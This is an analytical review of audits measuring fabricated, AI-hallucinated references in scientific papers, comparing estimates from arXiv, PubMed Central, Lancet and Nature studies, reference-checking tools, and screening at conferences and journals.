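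The team traced the authors named in hallucinated references only for arXiv. They were 22% less likely than authors in real references to match any known researcher. Those who did match one tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in real references from the same month and field. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. These results are roughly what we would expect from the experiments on individual models, because a model that combines parts of real references will most often use the names it has seen most often.

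The genuine references in the same papers were also skewed toward well-known authors. If models recommended many of those too, their effect on who gets cited could be much larger than the fabricated references alone suggest. But authors who know a field less well may cite its famous names more often even without a model's help, and the comparison does not separate these two explanations.

### What moderation and peer review missed

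arXiv does not peer-review submissions, but moderators reject some of them. One of the authors of the audit, Paul Ginsparg, founded arXiv, and the team could analyze 30,981 submissions that moderators had rejected since January 2022. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were hallucinated, compared with 0.39% in accepted ones. Even so, the team estimates that 78.8% of the nonexistent references passed moderation, because moderators accept so many more papers than they reject.

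arXiv had no systematic reference check. According to Zhao and colleagues, moderators may go by the title and abstract, or by an automated flag for something like an odd bibliography or bullet-point formatting, and they don't usually assess the reference list. They stopped about a fifth of the hallucinated references by rejecting papers that looked bad in other ways, so the share that got through doesn't measure how often a reference check would fail.

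To assess journals, the team compared preprints with their published versions. Of the 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with at least one unmatched reference, 3,992 had appeared in a journal or conference proceedings by December 2025. The team could compare both versions for the 2,241 that were in the open part of PubMed Central. An estimated 85.3% of the hallucinated references in these preprints remained in the published version, so authors, reviewers and editors together had removed about one in seven.

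That figure covers only papers that journals accepted. More than half of the 9,245 preprints had not been published by the end of 2025. Journals may have rejected some of these, perhaps because of their references, and others were probably still under review. The figure does show that peer review and copy-editing hardly affected the false references in the accepted papers.

To compare journals by prestige, the team sorted those in PubMed Central into ten groups by how often their papers become highly cited. The bottom group had a markedly higher rate of hallucinated references and the top group a markedly lower one. In the eight groups between them, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

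### Why the *Lancet* figure is so much lower

Part of the 65-fold gap arises because the *Lancet* figure averages three years, including 2023, when fabricated references were rare. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The papers it checked had about 39 references each with a PubMed ID, so about 0.013% of the references checked were fabricated. Comparing that with Yin's 0.27% for August 2025 reduces the gap to about twentyfold.

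The PubMed ID probably explains most of the remaining difference. The average paper in the *Lancet* sample had about 51 references, of which 11 or 12 had no ID. At Yin's rate, 10,000 such papers would contain nearly 1,400 hallucinated references, while the *Lancet* team found 51. If all the others lack an ID, about 1.2% of the references without an ID must be fabricated. That is nearly ninety times the rate among references with an ID, which is plausible because a nonexistent article can have a PubMed ID only by mistake.

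The figures for papers show a gap in the same direction. In Yin's sample of PubMed Central, the share of papers with a few unmatched references rose by about 143 per 10,000 over the study period. The *Lancet* team found a fabricated reference in 22 per 10,000 papers in 2025. This gap is about sevenfold. It should be smaller than the gap in references, because a paper with several fabricated references enters the *Lancet* count if just one of them has an ID. Checking which unmatched references in PubMed Central have an ID would test the explanation directly.

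The two teams may also have used Google Scholar differently. Once a paper is online, Google Scholar indexes its reference list, so a search for an invented title can lead back to the paper that cited it. Yin and colleagues required three mentions for this reason. If the *Lancet* team accepted a single mention, it would have counted many fabricated references as real.

Yin's figure could be too low or too high. It omits hallucinated references that have a real title, no title or an invented journal. But it also attributes the whole excess to language models, although paper mills that invent references by other means would add to it, and the rate of ordinary errors may have changed. Even if half of the excess in PubMed Central were ordinary error, which the students' hand check makes unlikely, the rate would still be about ten times the *Lancet* team's for late 2025.

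Yin's figure is therefore the better estimate of how common fabricated references are in biomedical papers, at roughly one reference in 370 by August 2025. It is little use to an editor, because it does not identify with certainty any paper that contains one. The *Lancet* audit found far fewer fabricated references, but it reached a verdict on each one, so a publisher can look up the reference and write to the authors.

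### How false references enter Google Scholar

To build a citation index, the operator collects papers, extracts their reference lists and tries to link each reference to a work already in the index. According to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not create a record for an unmatched reference. Google Scholar often does, and marks the record "[CITATION]". The record usually has no link or abstract, and all its details come from the papers that cite the supposed work.

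This has a legitimate use, since many real works are not online. But a fabricated reference can acquire a record in the same way and then collect citations like any other work. Library software may turn the reference into a catalog page that looks genuine. Chatbots that search the web can also be misled. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about one nonexistent article, it answered that the article existed and gave as its source a journal's web page that only cited it. A paid version sometimes identified the article as fake, depending on the wording of the question.

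Yin and colleagues measured how common such entries have become. They counted references for which they could find no record of an actual work, but whose titles Google Scholar listed as a citation or found in another paper. The share was above zero in all four archives before 2024 and rose steeply from that year. In PubMed Central it was already above half a percent in 2022, although many of those entries must be real books and articles that nobody has put online.

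The last search in the chain therefore becomes less reliable each year. A hallucinated reference passes Yin's test once three papers have mentioned it, so the method will miss more false references as more of them reach that number. A future audit that uses the same rule could understate how fast they are increasing. Raising the threshold would catch more false references but also reject more real works that are rarely cited.

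Some false references must be older than ChatGPT, but a reader's check weakened Tay's example of one. Tay had traced a nonexistent article, which had 43 citations in Google Scholar, to papers dated 2019 and 2021. The reader replied in a comment that the 2019 paper cites a different, real work, and that the 2021 date is almost certainly wrong because the journal's record indicates a submission in 2025. All 41 citing works that the reader could check were dated 31 December 2023 or later.

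The reader also found that most of the citations were not copies of one another. They included nine nonexistent books with different subtitles and years, and four supposed encyclopedia entries with different invented DOIs. Google Scholar had merged at least 30 distinct references into one record. This looks much more like many separate inventions by language models that had learned to associate the same authors with the same topic than like one human error that spread. The number of false references people produced before 2023 is unknown, but Yin's method does not require it, because the rate the method subtracts already includes any that the software failed to find.

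### The trend through late 2026

Only partial counts exist for 2026. In the largest, from the *Lancet* audit, the rate for the first seven weeks of the year was 11% higher than in the previous quarter. The rate had grown by an average of about 50% a quarter since mid-2024, so growth may have begun to slow, but seven weeks is too short to be sure.

Conferences also found more cases. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 3 hallucinated references by hand in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a large conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, where they affected 2.3% of papers. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers. None of these counts covers papers written in the second half of 2026, so they show that the problem was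 still growing at the start of the year but provide little evidence about the end of the year.

Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly list of links, appeared on November 28 under a headline that began "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The headline most likely refers to *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which two Stanford researchers had posted on November 2. They repeated the experiments behind 50 well-known findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding, from 2023, was that 55% of the citations were fake in short literature reviews written by ChatGPT. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation.

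Turner (2026), in a blog post about the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the best current models' fabrication rate as at or near zero. Queen and Zou are more guarded, noting that some models still fabricate citations. They class a finding as expired when the fitted trend falls to a fifth of the original effect or less, which for this finding would still allow a fabrication rate of up to 11%.

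Other tests of recent models are less encouraging. In the biomedical test of 26 models without web search, those first released in 2026 still fabricated references in about a third of their responses. The results may be closer than they look, because that test counted responses rather than individual references. If each response listed ten references, and each reference had a 4% chance of being fabricated, about a third of the responses would contain at least one fabricated reference. Biomedical questions may also be harder than the topics of the 2023 experiment.

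Which models authors use also matters. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that free and low-cost models' hallucination rates for legal citations are probably not improving. If the same is true of research papers, better results from the leading models will not help authors who use the free ones. In a later article for the Singapore Management University library, Tay attributes almost all fabricated references in papers to general-purpose chatbots that write them without looking anything up.

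Queen and Zou tested models rather than published papers, so their result gives reason to expect fewer new fabrications but does not show that the number in print has fallen. Any decline will take time to appear in journals, since most biomedical papers submitted in the fall of 2026 will be published in 2027.

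## How an estimate of 17% missing references fell to 0.14%

Yin and colleagues allowed for their software's ordinary failures by subtracting the share of references it could not find in papers from before ChatGPT. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, made no such correction and reported the audit's own failures as a finding. The audit covered 50 arXiv survey papers about language models. In the first version, from January 2026, İlter reported that the software could not trace 939 of 5,514 references (17.0%) to any existing work, and called them "phantoms".

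İlter, who works at Bakırçay University in Turkey, withdrew the 17% estimate in November 2026. The second version of the paper, retitled *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, reports 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that the repaired audit could check, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). None of the first audit's 939 phantoms corresponds to a fabricated reference, and that audit flagged none of the 13, so its precision and recall were both zero.

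### Where the 17% came from

The original software extracted the text of each PDF and searched every entry for a DOI or an arXiv number. If the identifier led to a page, the software accepted the reference. If there was no identifier, or the DOI failed, it searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar and scored the best result:

similarity = 100 × (1 − *d*/*m*),

where *d* is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and *m* is the length of the longer text. The software accepted a score of 85 or more. It treated a score from 50 to 85 as a real work with careless details, and anything below 50 as a phantom.

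Much of the trouble began with extracting text from the PDFs. Extraction recovered nothing from 16 of the papers, so all 5,514 references came from the other 34. Many of these references were damaged, often because they had lost the spaces between words. The software set aside any entry in which spaces made up less than 10% of the characters. Ordinary English has 15% to 18%, so an entry could lose a third of its spaces and still be searched for, using run-together words that appear in no title.

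The DOI search also introduced errors. Its pattern accepted any run of letters, digits and common punctuation after the prefix, so it captured too much text. If the extracted text had no space after a DOI ending in 3571730, for example, the software could read the ending as 3571730.URL. That DOI isn't registered, so the look-up would fail even though the paper exists. Other DOIs were cut short. İlter's table of "hallucinated" DOIs includes 29 that stop after "ar", where the DOI of an arXiv paper continues with "Xiv". İlter gave PDF extraction as the likely cause but still counted them as phantoms.

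The first version already contained evidence against its 17% estimate. İlter classed 737 of the 939 phantoms as real papers that the software had failed to match because of damaged text, 154 as references with broken DOIs, and only 48, or 0.9% of all references, as pure inventions. İlter still called 17% a probable lower bound, and calculated that the rate would be 26.7% if three in ten of the inconclusive references were also phantoms.

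Some of the statistics cannot be reproduced, and the table showing how the phantom rate changes with the two thresholds contradicts the paper's definitions. A phantom is a reference that scores below the lower threshold, so changing the upper threshold cannot change the number of phantoms. But in the table, raising only the upper threshold from 85 to 90 increases the rate from 17.0% to 19.8%. A careful reader could have noticed this in January without access to the data.

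İlter had also misstated the study period, which undermines the reported trend. The first version described a nearly flat phantom rate over 16 months and interpreted it as an equilibrium between AI-assisted writing and the limited capacity of reviewers. But software that fails equally often every month would also produce a flat rate. İlter then calculated that, if each generation of papers inherited its references from the last, half of all references would be untraceable after 3.7 generations. With the corrected rate, the same formula gives about 480 generations.

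### What the repair changed

For the second version, İlter read the bibliographies from source files instead of PDFs. Authors who write in LaTeX, the typesetting system common in computer science, usually upload their source files to arXiv, which produces the PDF from them. In these files each reference is a separate entry, often with labeled fields for title, author and year, so a column break can't split it. The method works well for arXiv, but most journals don't publish source files.

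The repaired audit also records "not found" and "not checked" as different outcomes. A database may return nothing because it has no record of the work, or because it has received too many queries and is blocking new ones. Software that treats both as a failed match will report more phantom references whenever a server is busy. Separating the two also gives the right denominator for the fabrication rate, which should exclude references that could not be checked.

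İlter then added a comparison of authors. The original software had accepted any entry with a working DOI, arXiv number or web link without comparing the entry with the linked page, so it would have passed a completely invented article with a working link. The audit had therefore missed some of the most common signs of a false reference, in addition to wrongly flagging hundreds of real works.

Finally, İlter checked 326 references by hand. If these were the references that the software had flagged, and they included all 13 fabrications, only 4% of the flags were right. In that case, better software had lowered the estimate from 17% to 3.6%, which was still 25 times too high, and the hand check lowered it to 0.14%.

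### Real titles with false authors

Some of the fabrications that İlter confirmed are chimeric references. One of them has the correct arXiv identifier of the work it distorts. An identifier check opens the right record, and a title check finds the title there. Both checks pass because the identifier and title are correct, so adding the title check does not help catch an error in the authors.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a similar reference in a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reference lists "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning" as a 2023 EMNLP conference paper by Zayne Sprague, Xi Ye, Kyle Richardson and Greg Durrett. The MuSR paper exists, but it was published at the ICLR conference in 2024. Richardson is not one of its authors, and the reference omits two people who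 are.

A title search finds an exact match for this reference. Three of the four author names are correct, including the first, so a check that compares only the first author or requires most names to match would also pass it. A stricter check would catch the error but would also flag many correct references, because authors shorten long lists to "et al.", use initials, and spell names in different ways.

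The scoring formula that Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, published for a free checking tool shows how hard it is to find a good setting. When the title matches well but the authors do not, the tool calculates

confidence = title similarity − 0.5 × (100 − author similarity),

where author similarity is the percentage of the real authors' surnames that appear in the reference. The MuSR paper has five authors and the chimeric reference names three of them, so author similarity is 60 and confidence is 80. An honest reference to "Sprague et al." names one of the five, which gives an author similarity of 20 and a confidence of only 60. The tool also deducts points for names it does not recognize, which would lower the score of the chimeric reference, but the basic formula ranks the two the wrong way round.

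Similar difficulties may explain why İlter's automatic author comparison caught only two of nine such references. They also appear in a much larger test. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) built a set of 2,526 references, mostly by altering real ones in known ways, and asked twelve language models to identify the false ones without looking anything up. Almost every model had the most trouble with real papers given another paper's authors and with titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. The models caught nearly all of the cruder errors, such as placeholder names and nonexistent journals.

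Other false references have a working identifier that belongs to an unrelated paper, as many did in the experiment by Linardon and colleagues. Of the 100 hallucinated references Ansari classified, 33 had this fault, either as the main one or a secondary one. In the test by Kim and colleagues, a program that checked only whether the DOI worked caught just 22% of the false references.

Chimeric references are sometimes hard to tell from careless ones. The MuSR reference, for example, could be called a fabrication or a real paper cited with bad metadata. Kim and colleagues report that conferences have not agreed on a definition, and that the choice of definition affects which checker performs best. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong, and ignores differences in year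 or venue. By that standard, about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contains at least two likely hallucinated references.

The list that Ansari used, compiled by a company that sells a reference checker, has at least one such reference in only about 1% of the NeurIPS papers scanned. Much of the gap may come from how the two audits treat references that list the wrong authors. Part of it may also come from false positives in the audit by Russinovich and colleagues, who describe their cases only as "likely", whereas people at the company confirmed each of theirs.

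### Eleven of the thirteen in two papers

One survey in İlter's sample contains seven of the 13 fabricated references and another contains four. The overall rate is therefore less certain than its interval of 0.08% to 0.25% suggests, because the standard formula treats the 13 fabrications as independent. A sample of 50 papers could easily have included neither survey, which would make the rate 2 in about 8,500, or 0.02%. It could also easily have included two more like them, which would make the rate 0.25%, the top of the interval.

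Such clustering is compatible with the pattern in the larger archives, where false references are spread thinly over many papers. İlter's two surveys have 336 and 194 references, and about 2% of each list is fabricated. Yin and colleagues grouped papers by the share of their references that was unmatched, and found most of the growth in the lowest band, up to 10%, where both surveys would fall.

The length of the reference lists may account for much of the apparent difference. If 2% of an author's references are fabricated, a survey with 336 entries will contain about seven false ones, but a paper with 50 will contain only one on average. The same carelessness then looks like a cluster in the survey and an isolated slip in the shorter paper. Of the 53 affected NeurIPS papers, 49 contain one or two hallucinated references and four contain between 4 and 13. Ansari instead takes this as evidence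 of two kinds of author, those who use AI to fill a few gaps and those who rely on it throughout. That may be true, but drawing that conclusion would require comparing the lengths of the papers' reference lists.

Other audits found the same mix of many lightly affected papers and a few heavily affected ones. The four worst NeurIPS papers contain 25 to 31 of the 100 hallucinated references, which is close to the concentration in the *Lancet* data. *GhostCite* (2026), an archival analysis of computer-science papers, reports that 11.3% of the affected papers contain more than one invalid citation. *Testing Our Foundations*, the computing-education audit, confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. İlter's sample probably happened to include two of the worse cases, and it was too small to include many of the lightly affected papers.

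Copying can also spread a single false reference to many papers. *GhostCite* found the same erroneous title in 16 papers. Ansari traced a false reference in a NeurIPS paper to an earlier preprint, whose authors had since corrected it, and suggests that a language model learned the entry from the preprint and reproduced it. An author who copied the entry from the preprint's bibliography would have produced the same error.

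### Five public checkers compared

Editors and authors can check references with free tools instead of building a system like İlter's. In July 2026 Badalova and Mayr published a comparison of five such tools, using three scholarly documents with 24, 15 and 65 references. They checked every reference by hand and found 3, 4 and 26 problematic ones. The problems included wrong titles, authors and venues, DOIs that failed or led elsewhere, works they could not verify, and errors about whether a paper had been published.

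The last column of the table adds up each tool's right answers: bad references flagged and good ones accepted.

| Tool | What it compares | Where it looks | Bad references missed (of 33) | Right answers (of 104) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | Title, authors, journal, year, DOI | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | 2 | 68 |
| HalluCiteChecker | Title | Stored copies of ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP | 15 | 69 |
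| Hallucinator | Title, authors, DOI, arXiv number | At least eight databases, including PubMed | 4 | 72 |
| HalRef | Title, authors, year | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP, OpenAlex | 9 | 42 |
| RefChecker | Bibliographic details, then a web search for suspicious cases | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP, ACL Anthology | 1 | 67 |

A program that accepted every reference would have given 71 right answers. Only Hallucinator did better, with 72. The comparison is a little unfair, since a checker that never flags anything is useless, but it shows how many good references the tools reject to find the bad ones.

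HalluCiteChecker missed the most because of its design. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) built it to run on a laptop without an internet connection or a generative model, because reviewers may not be allowed to upload confidential manuscripts to outside services. It accepts any reference whose title is at least 90% similar to one in its stored databases, so it cannot detect a wrong author, venue or DOI. An 80-character title can differ from the real one by eight characters and still pass. The databases cover mainly computer science and arXiv preprints, so the tool is also likely to flag a correct reference to a history book or a medical trial.

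CheckIfExist and RefChecker missed almost no bad references, but each flagged about half of the good ones. CheckIfExist's published procedure suggests one reason. When a first look-up raises doubts, the tool checks all three databases and marks any author not listed in all of them as possibly fabricated. If one database does not have the paper, the tool therefore marks every real author this way. Abbonato reports no test of how often this happens or of the tool's overall accuracy.

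RefChecker reports both errors and milder warnings, so its result depends heavily on whether warnings count as flags. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a paper about how a language model handles false claims, includes a RefChecker run on 26 of its own references. The tool reported no errors and 19 warnings. A hand check traced all 19 to harmless differences, such as a preprint that had since appeared at a conference or two forms of a conference's name. An editor who followed up every warning would have looked up 19 sound references.

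HalRef did worst. Its author designed it for the two-column format of one family of conferences, so it may have misread documents in other layouts. Badalova and Mayr say that faulty PDF extraction, which also ruined İlter's first audit, is a common problem for these tools.

The test is too small to rank the tools reliably. One document supplied 26 of the 33 bad references, so the miss counts mostly reflect how the tools handled that document, and a difference of one miss between RefChecker and CheckIfExist is not meaningful. The false flags are more informative because they come from 71 references. Every tool produced too many of them for an editor to reject a paper, or accuse its authors, based on a flag alone. Badalova and Mayr conclude that a person should check the title, authors, venue and DOI of every flagged reference.

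Using a language model does not remove this need. In the larger test by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the false references when it could make up to five database look-ups for each, but it also flagged 48% of the real ones. It tended to call a reference false as soon as one database had no record of it. Without look-ups, the model did worse on new work, with its rate of false flags rising from 41% to 76% on references to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them published after its training data ended.

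Results from hosted models can also change without warning. On the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of real references in May 2026 and 15% in September. Kim and colleagues attribute this to changes in the online service they used to run the model. An audit that relies on such a model may therefore be impossible to repeat a few months later. The benchmark's answer key also had to be corrected after a later check showed that 27 entries labeled as false were real papers.

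The two methods worked best in sequence, with a conventional program looking up each reference first and a language model examining only those the program could not decide. Together they caught 99% of the false references and flagged 3.7% of the real ones. Kim and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on performance, because they developed the program alongside the benchmark. At the same error rates, İlter's 9,012 references would produce about 13 correct flags and 330 false ones, roughly as many as İlter checked by hand.

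## Nature's hand-checked sample and screening by journals and conferences

İlter's estimate became believable only after a person looked up the flagged references. Naddaf and Quill also relied on manual checks for their *Nature* count, published in April 2026. They worked with Grounded AI, the company where Morley heads product, on a sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The company's software ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand.

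Grounded AI drew the sample at random from Crossref and from Europe PMC, an archive of biomedical papers. It took the same number of publications per month from each of five large publishers: Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. Journal articles, book chapters and conference papers were eligible, in every field these publishers cover.

The software searched scholarly databases and the web for each reference and compared it with the closest match. A wrong title, DOI or journal counted as a major problem, as did missing authors. The software gave particular weight to missing works that should have been easy to find, such as papers in journals that the databases index.

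To learn which errors are typical of AI, the company also had two language models write 20,000 synthetic papers and recorded the citation errors they made most often. A publication's risk score depended on how many of its references had major problems and how likely those problems were to come from a language model.

Among the 100 publications with the highest scores, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. Another 22 were false positives, often because the software misread a journal's reference style. The journalists could not classify the remaining 13. Some of these cited regional journals in languages other than English, and others had errors that a person could plausibly have made.

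The software was therefore correct for 65% to 78% of the publications at the top of its ranking. That is higher than the free checkers' precision of about 50%, but it is measured per publication rather than per reference. A publication with five flagged references counts as a success for the software even if only one is fabricated, whereas the same result would count as four errors for the free checkers.

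### From 65 publications to 110,000

Sixty-five in 4,000 is 1.6%. At that rate, about 114,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 would contain a fabricated reference, which Naddaf and Quill report as "more than 110,000". Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by about a quarter in either direction, so a second similar sample could easily have given 86,000 or 142,000. If all 13 unresolved publications contain a fabricated reference, the estimate rises to about 136,000.

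The sample also does not represent the 7 million very well. It gives Sage as much weight as Elsevier, which publishes far more, but this probably matters little because the analysis found no clear differences among the five publishers. The exclusion of all other publishers matters more. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science, a research-data company, expects the true number to be higher because smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking references.

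The hand check may have missed even more, because it stopped at 100 publications and the software had found some risk in a few hundred others. An audit that checked every flagged paper gives an idea of how much such a cut-off can miss. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), by the three researchers who built HalluCiteChecker, examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences, the main ones on language processing. Their software flagged references in 2,950 papers, and they confirmed by hand that 295 of these contained a fabricated reference.

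| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabrication | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |

Papers with a single flag were nearly always false alarms, but they still made up the largest group of affected papers. If the researchers had ranked the papers by number of flags and checked only the top 2.5%, the same share as in the *Nature* analysis, they would have found about 136 of the 295 affected papers, or 46%. If *Nature*'s cut-off missed the same proportion, its sample contained about 140 affected publications, and the estimate for 2025 would be close to 250,000 instead of 110,000. Grounded AI's score also takes the type of error into account, so it probably ranks papers better than a count of flags does, and 250,000 may be too high. Still, 110,000 is more likely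 to be too low than too high.

The estimate could also be too high. The analysis included no publications from before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how many of the 65 would have turned up anyway through human error. The scoring reduces this problem by favoring errors typical of language models. Yin and colleagues did subtract an earlier error rate, and found that the share of PubMed Central papers with untraceable references had risen by about 1.4 percentage points since 2020. That is close to Nature's 1.6%, considering how differently the two teams worked.

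### One reference under six definitions

Several other audits cover computer-science conferences. Most give the share of papers affected, but they do not all count the same thing, which makes their results harder to compare. A citation in a submission to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, is a useful test case. It cites "Measuring massive multitask language understanding", a real and famous paper, and gives the correct conference, year and first three authors. The other seven people it lists did not write the paper, and some of them do not exist.

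Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, count this reference as hallucinated. (GPTZero is a New York company that sells a reference checker and a detector of AI-written text.) They do not count a faulty reference if its title and authors clearly match a real source, whatever its other errors, but this reference's authors do not match. *Testing Our Foundations*, the computing-education audit, would also count it, because the invented names are verifiably false.

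Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, would put it in a separate category for references in which more than half of the listed authors did not write the work. They use "mysterious citation" only for references whose title does not exist at the cited place.

The other three audits would not flag it. *GhostCite* compares only titles. Sakai and colleagues count a reference only if at least two key details, such as the authors and page numbers, match no reliable source. Naddaf and Quill looked for works that do not seem to exist, and this one exists.

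Of the 30 hallucinated references in *Testing Our Foundations*, 17 attach false details to a real title, and all 17 include at least one invented author. An audit that compared only titles would have missed these 17, more than half of the total. Sakai and colleagues' definition covers some of them, but their software would not have found them. Like HalluCiteChecker, it passed any reference with a real title, so nobody checked the authors.

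Some definitions also include errors that have nothing to do with AI. *GhostCite* classes 135 of its roughly 740 invalid references as wrong details of real works. One of these errors is a wrong title that the team found in 16 papers. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for peer review, produces the same wrong title. GPTZero's list of hallucinated references at NeurIPS 2025 includes two whose author is given as "Firstname Lastname". These may come from a language model or from an author who forgot to fill in a template.

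Finding a document online doesn't always prove that a reference is genuine. Bienz and colleagues counted one reference as mysterious although a text with exactly that title is on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can post papers. Someone uploaded the text on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline, with empty figures and bullet points in place of paragraphs. The same account has since posted 40 similar papers.

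### Rates at computer-science conferences

*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, contains the list that Ansari later classified. The table shows their result alongside those of the other conference audits.

| Audit | Conferences | Affected papers, earlier | Affected papers, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Language processing | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
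| Bienz and colleagues | High-performance computing | none (2021) | 3.7% (2025) |
| *GhostCite* | AI and computer security | 0.89% (average, 2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE Technical Symposium | 3 papers (2025) | 2.3% (2026) |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS | not examined | 1.1% (2025) |

The audit with the most checking by hand found the highest rate. Bienz and colleagues let their software accept a reference only if it found a perfect match. They checked the remaining 5 to 10 references per paper by comparing each with the closest record or looking it up in the cited volume. They found 38 mysterious citations in 13 of 353 papers. The share of papers affected ranged from under 2% to nearly 6% across the four conferences, but with only 13 such papers, chance could explain much of that variation.

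Sakai and colleagues checked a narrower range of references. Their software examined only those that mentioned arXiv or a language-processing venue, so it would have missed a reference to a fabricated article in a medical journal. This is another reason their 2.59% is a lower bound.

The rates for earlier years also differ. Bienz and colleagues found nothing in the 2021 proceedings, while *GhostCite* found invalid references in 0.76% to 0.98% of papers in every year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, about three papers in a set of 353 would have invalid references. Definitions must explain part of the difference, because Bienz and colleagues ignored misspellings and small omissions in titles. *GhostCite* also reports a smaller proportional rise (81%) because its starting level already included ordinary mistakes. Subtracting that level, as Yin and colleagues did, leaves an increase of 0.7 percentage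 points in 2025, compared with 2.3 points in the audit by Sakai and colleagues.

The trend is much harder to see in unverified flags. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of language-processing papers with at least one flagged reference rose by about a quarter, from 14.3% to 18.1%, while the share with a confirmed fabrication rose ninefold. Most flags were software errors, which were common in both years.

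At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six conferences that Sakai and colleagues examined, 3.7% of papers contained fabricated references. Nearly 70% of these papers were in the main conference or its companion volume. At the two earlier conferences of 2025, about half of the affected papers were in workshops, which are usually less selective. By EMNLP, therefore, most of the affected papers were of the kind that reviewers examine most closely.

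Disclosure rules did little to expose the problem. All four high-performance computing conferences required authors to acknowledge any use of generative AI, but none of the papers acknowledged using it for citations. One paper reported using AI only for grammatical edits, but it cited a real work with a web link that ended in a tag added by ChatGPT.

### Screening at conferences

Conferences have also begun to check references before they publish a paper. The most detailed figures come from ICLR 2026. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in the submissions and flagged 9,000, or 1.3%, for a manual check. The program chairs told Naddaf and Quill that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. They rejected every manuscript with a confirmed hallucinated reference, but would not say how many they rejected for this reason.

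A retrospective by ICLR's chairs describes how they reached these decisions. The area chairs, who oversee groups of submissions, checked the flagged references first, and the program chairs then rechecked all of them. At least three people therefore examined each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. The chairs report a "significant false positive rate". For example, the system flagged references to foreign-language papers whose titles the authors had translated into English.

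The retrospective also gives an upper limit for the number that the chairs withheld. The conference rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without full review for violations of every kind, so it rejected at most 4% for hallucinated references, and the real share may be well below that. *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (Reiter, 2026), by an editor of the language-processing journal *Transactions of the ACL*, reports that such desk rejections reach two thirds of the journal's submissions in some months, most often for wrong formatting.

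These figures do not fit well with GPTZero's earlier and better-known result. In December 2025, Esau and colleagues scanned 300 ICLR submissions, flagged 90 and confirmed a hallucinated reference in 50, or 17%. If those 300 were typical, about 3,250 submissions contained one, more than four times the number of desk rejections for all reasons. Authors withdrew 5,042 submissions, some perhaps before they could be desk-rejected. But GPTZero's tool flagged 30% of the December sample, compared with about 5% of all submissions by the chairs' count. Either the 300 papers were unusual, or the company later set the tool to flag less, or the chairs' figure of 1,000 leaves out papers that someone had already cleared. Until one of these explanations is confirmed, 17% is not a safe estimate for the whole conference.

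The company says its tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations but doesn't describe the test behind that figure. It acknowledges false positives are more frequent, because the tool flags anything it cannot find online.

Reviewers for ACL 2026 spotted nonexistent references in a number of submissions, which the organizers rejected. The more than 100 accepted papers that Badalova and Mayr mention were identified only when the authors sent in their final versions. ACL's program chairs explain that they could use an automated checker at that point because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. Senior members of the program committee then confirmed each case by hand.

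Later conferences in the field moved the automated check earlier. GPTZero announced that it would screen every reference in every submission to EMNLP 2026. Senior committee members would verify the flags, and authors could face penalties. Reiter wrote in September 2026 that ACL Rolling Review, the shared system that handles submissions to these conferences, had recently begun to use detection tools and to ask its meta-reviewers, who summarize each paper's reviews, to check suspect papers by hand.

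ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) puts submissions in the May 2026 round at about 17,000. Papers in the audit by Sakai and colleagues averaged some 42 references each. At that rate, screening the whole round would mean checking roughly 700,000 references, about as many as at ICLR.

### Screening at journals

Journals' figures are harder to compare. The *Review of International Political Economy* received about 100 manuscripts in January 2026, and Alison Johnston rejected 25% of them because of fake references. Johnston had looked up the suspicious references personally, so these cases are confirmed, but they come from one journal in one month. The high share fits the high rate Yin and colleagues found for SSRN, the social-science archive.

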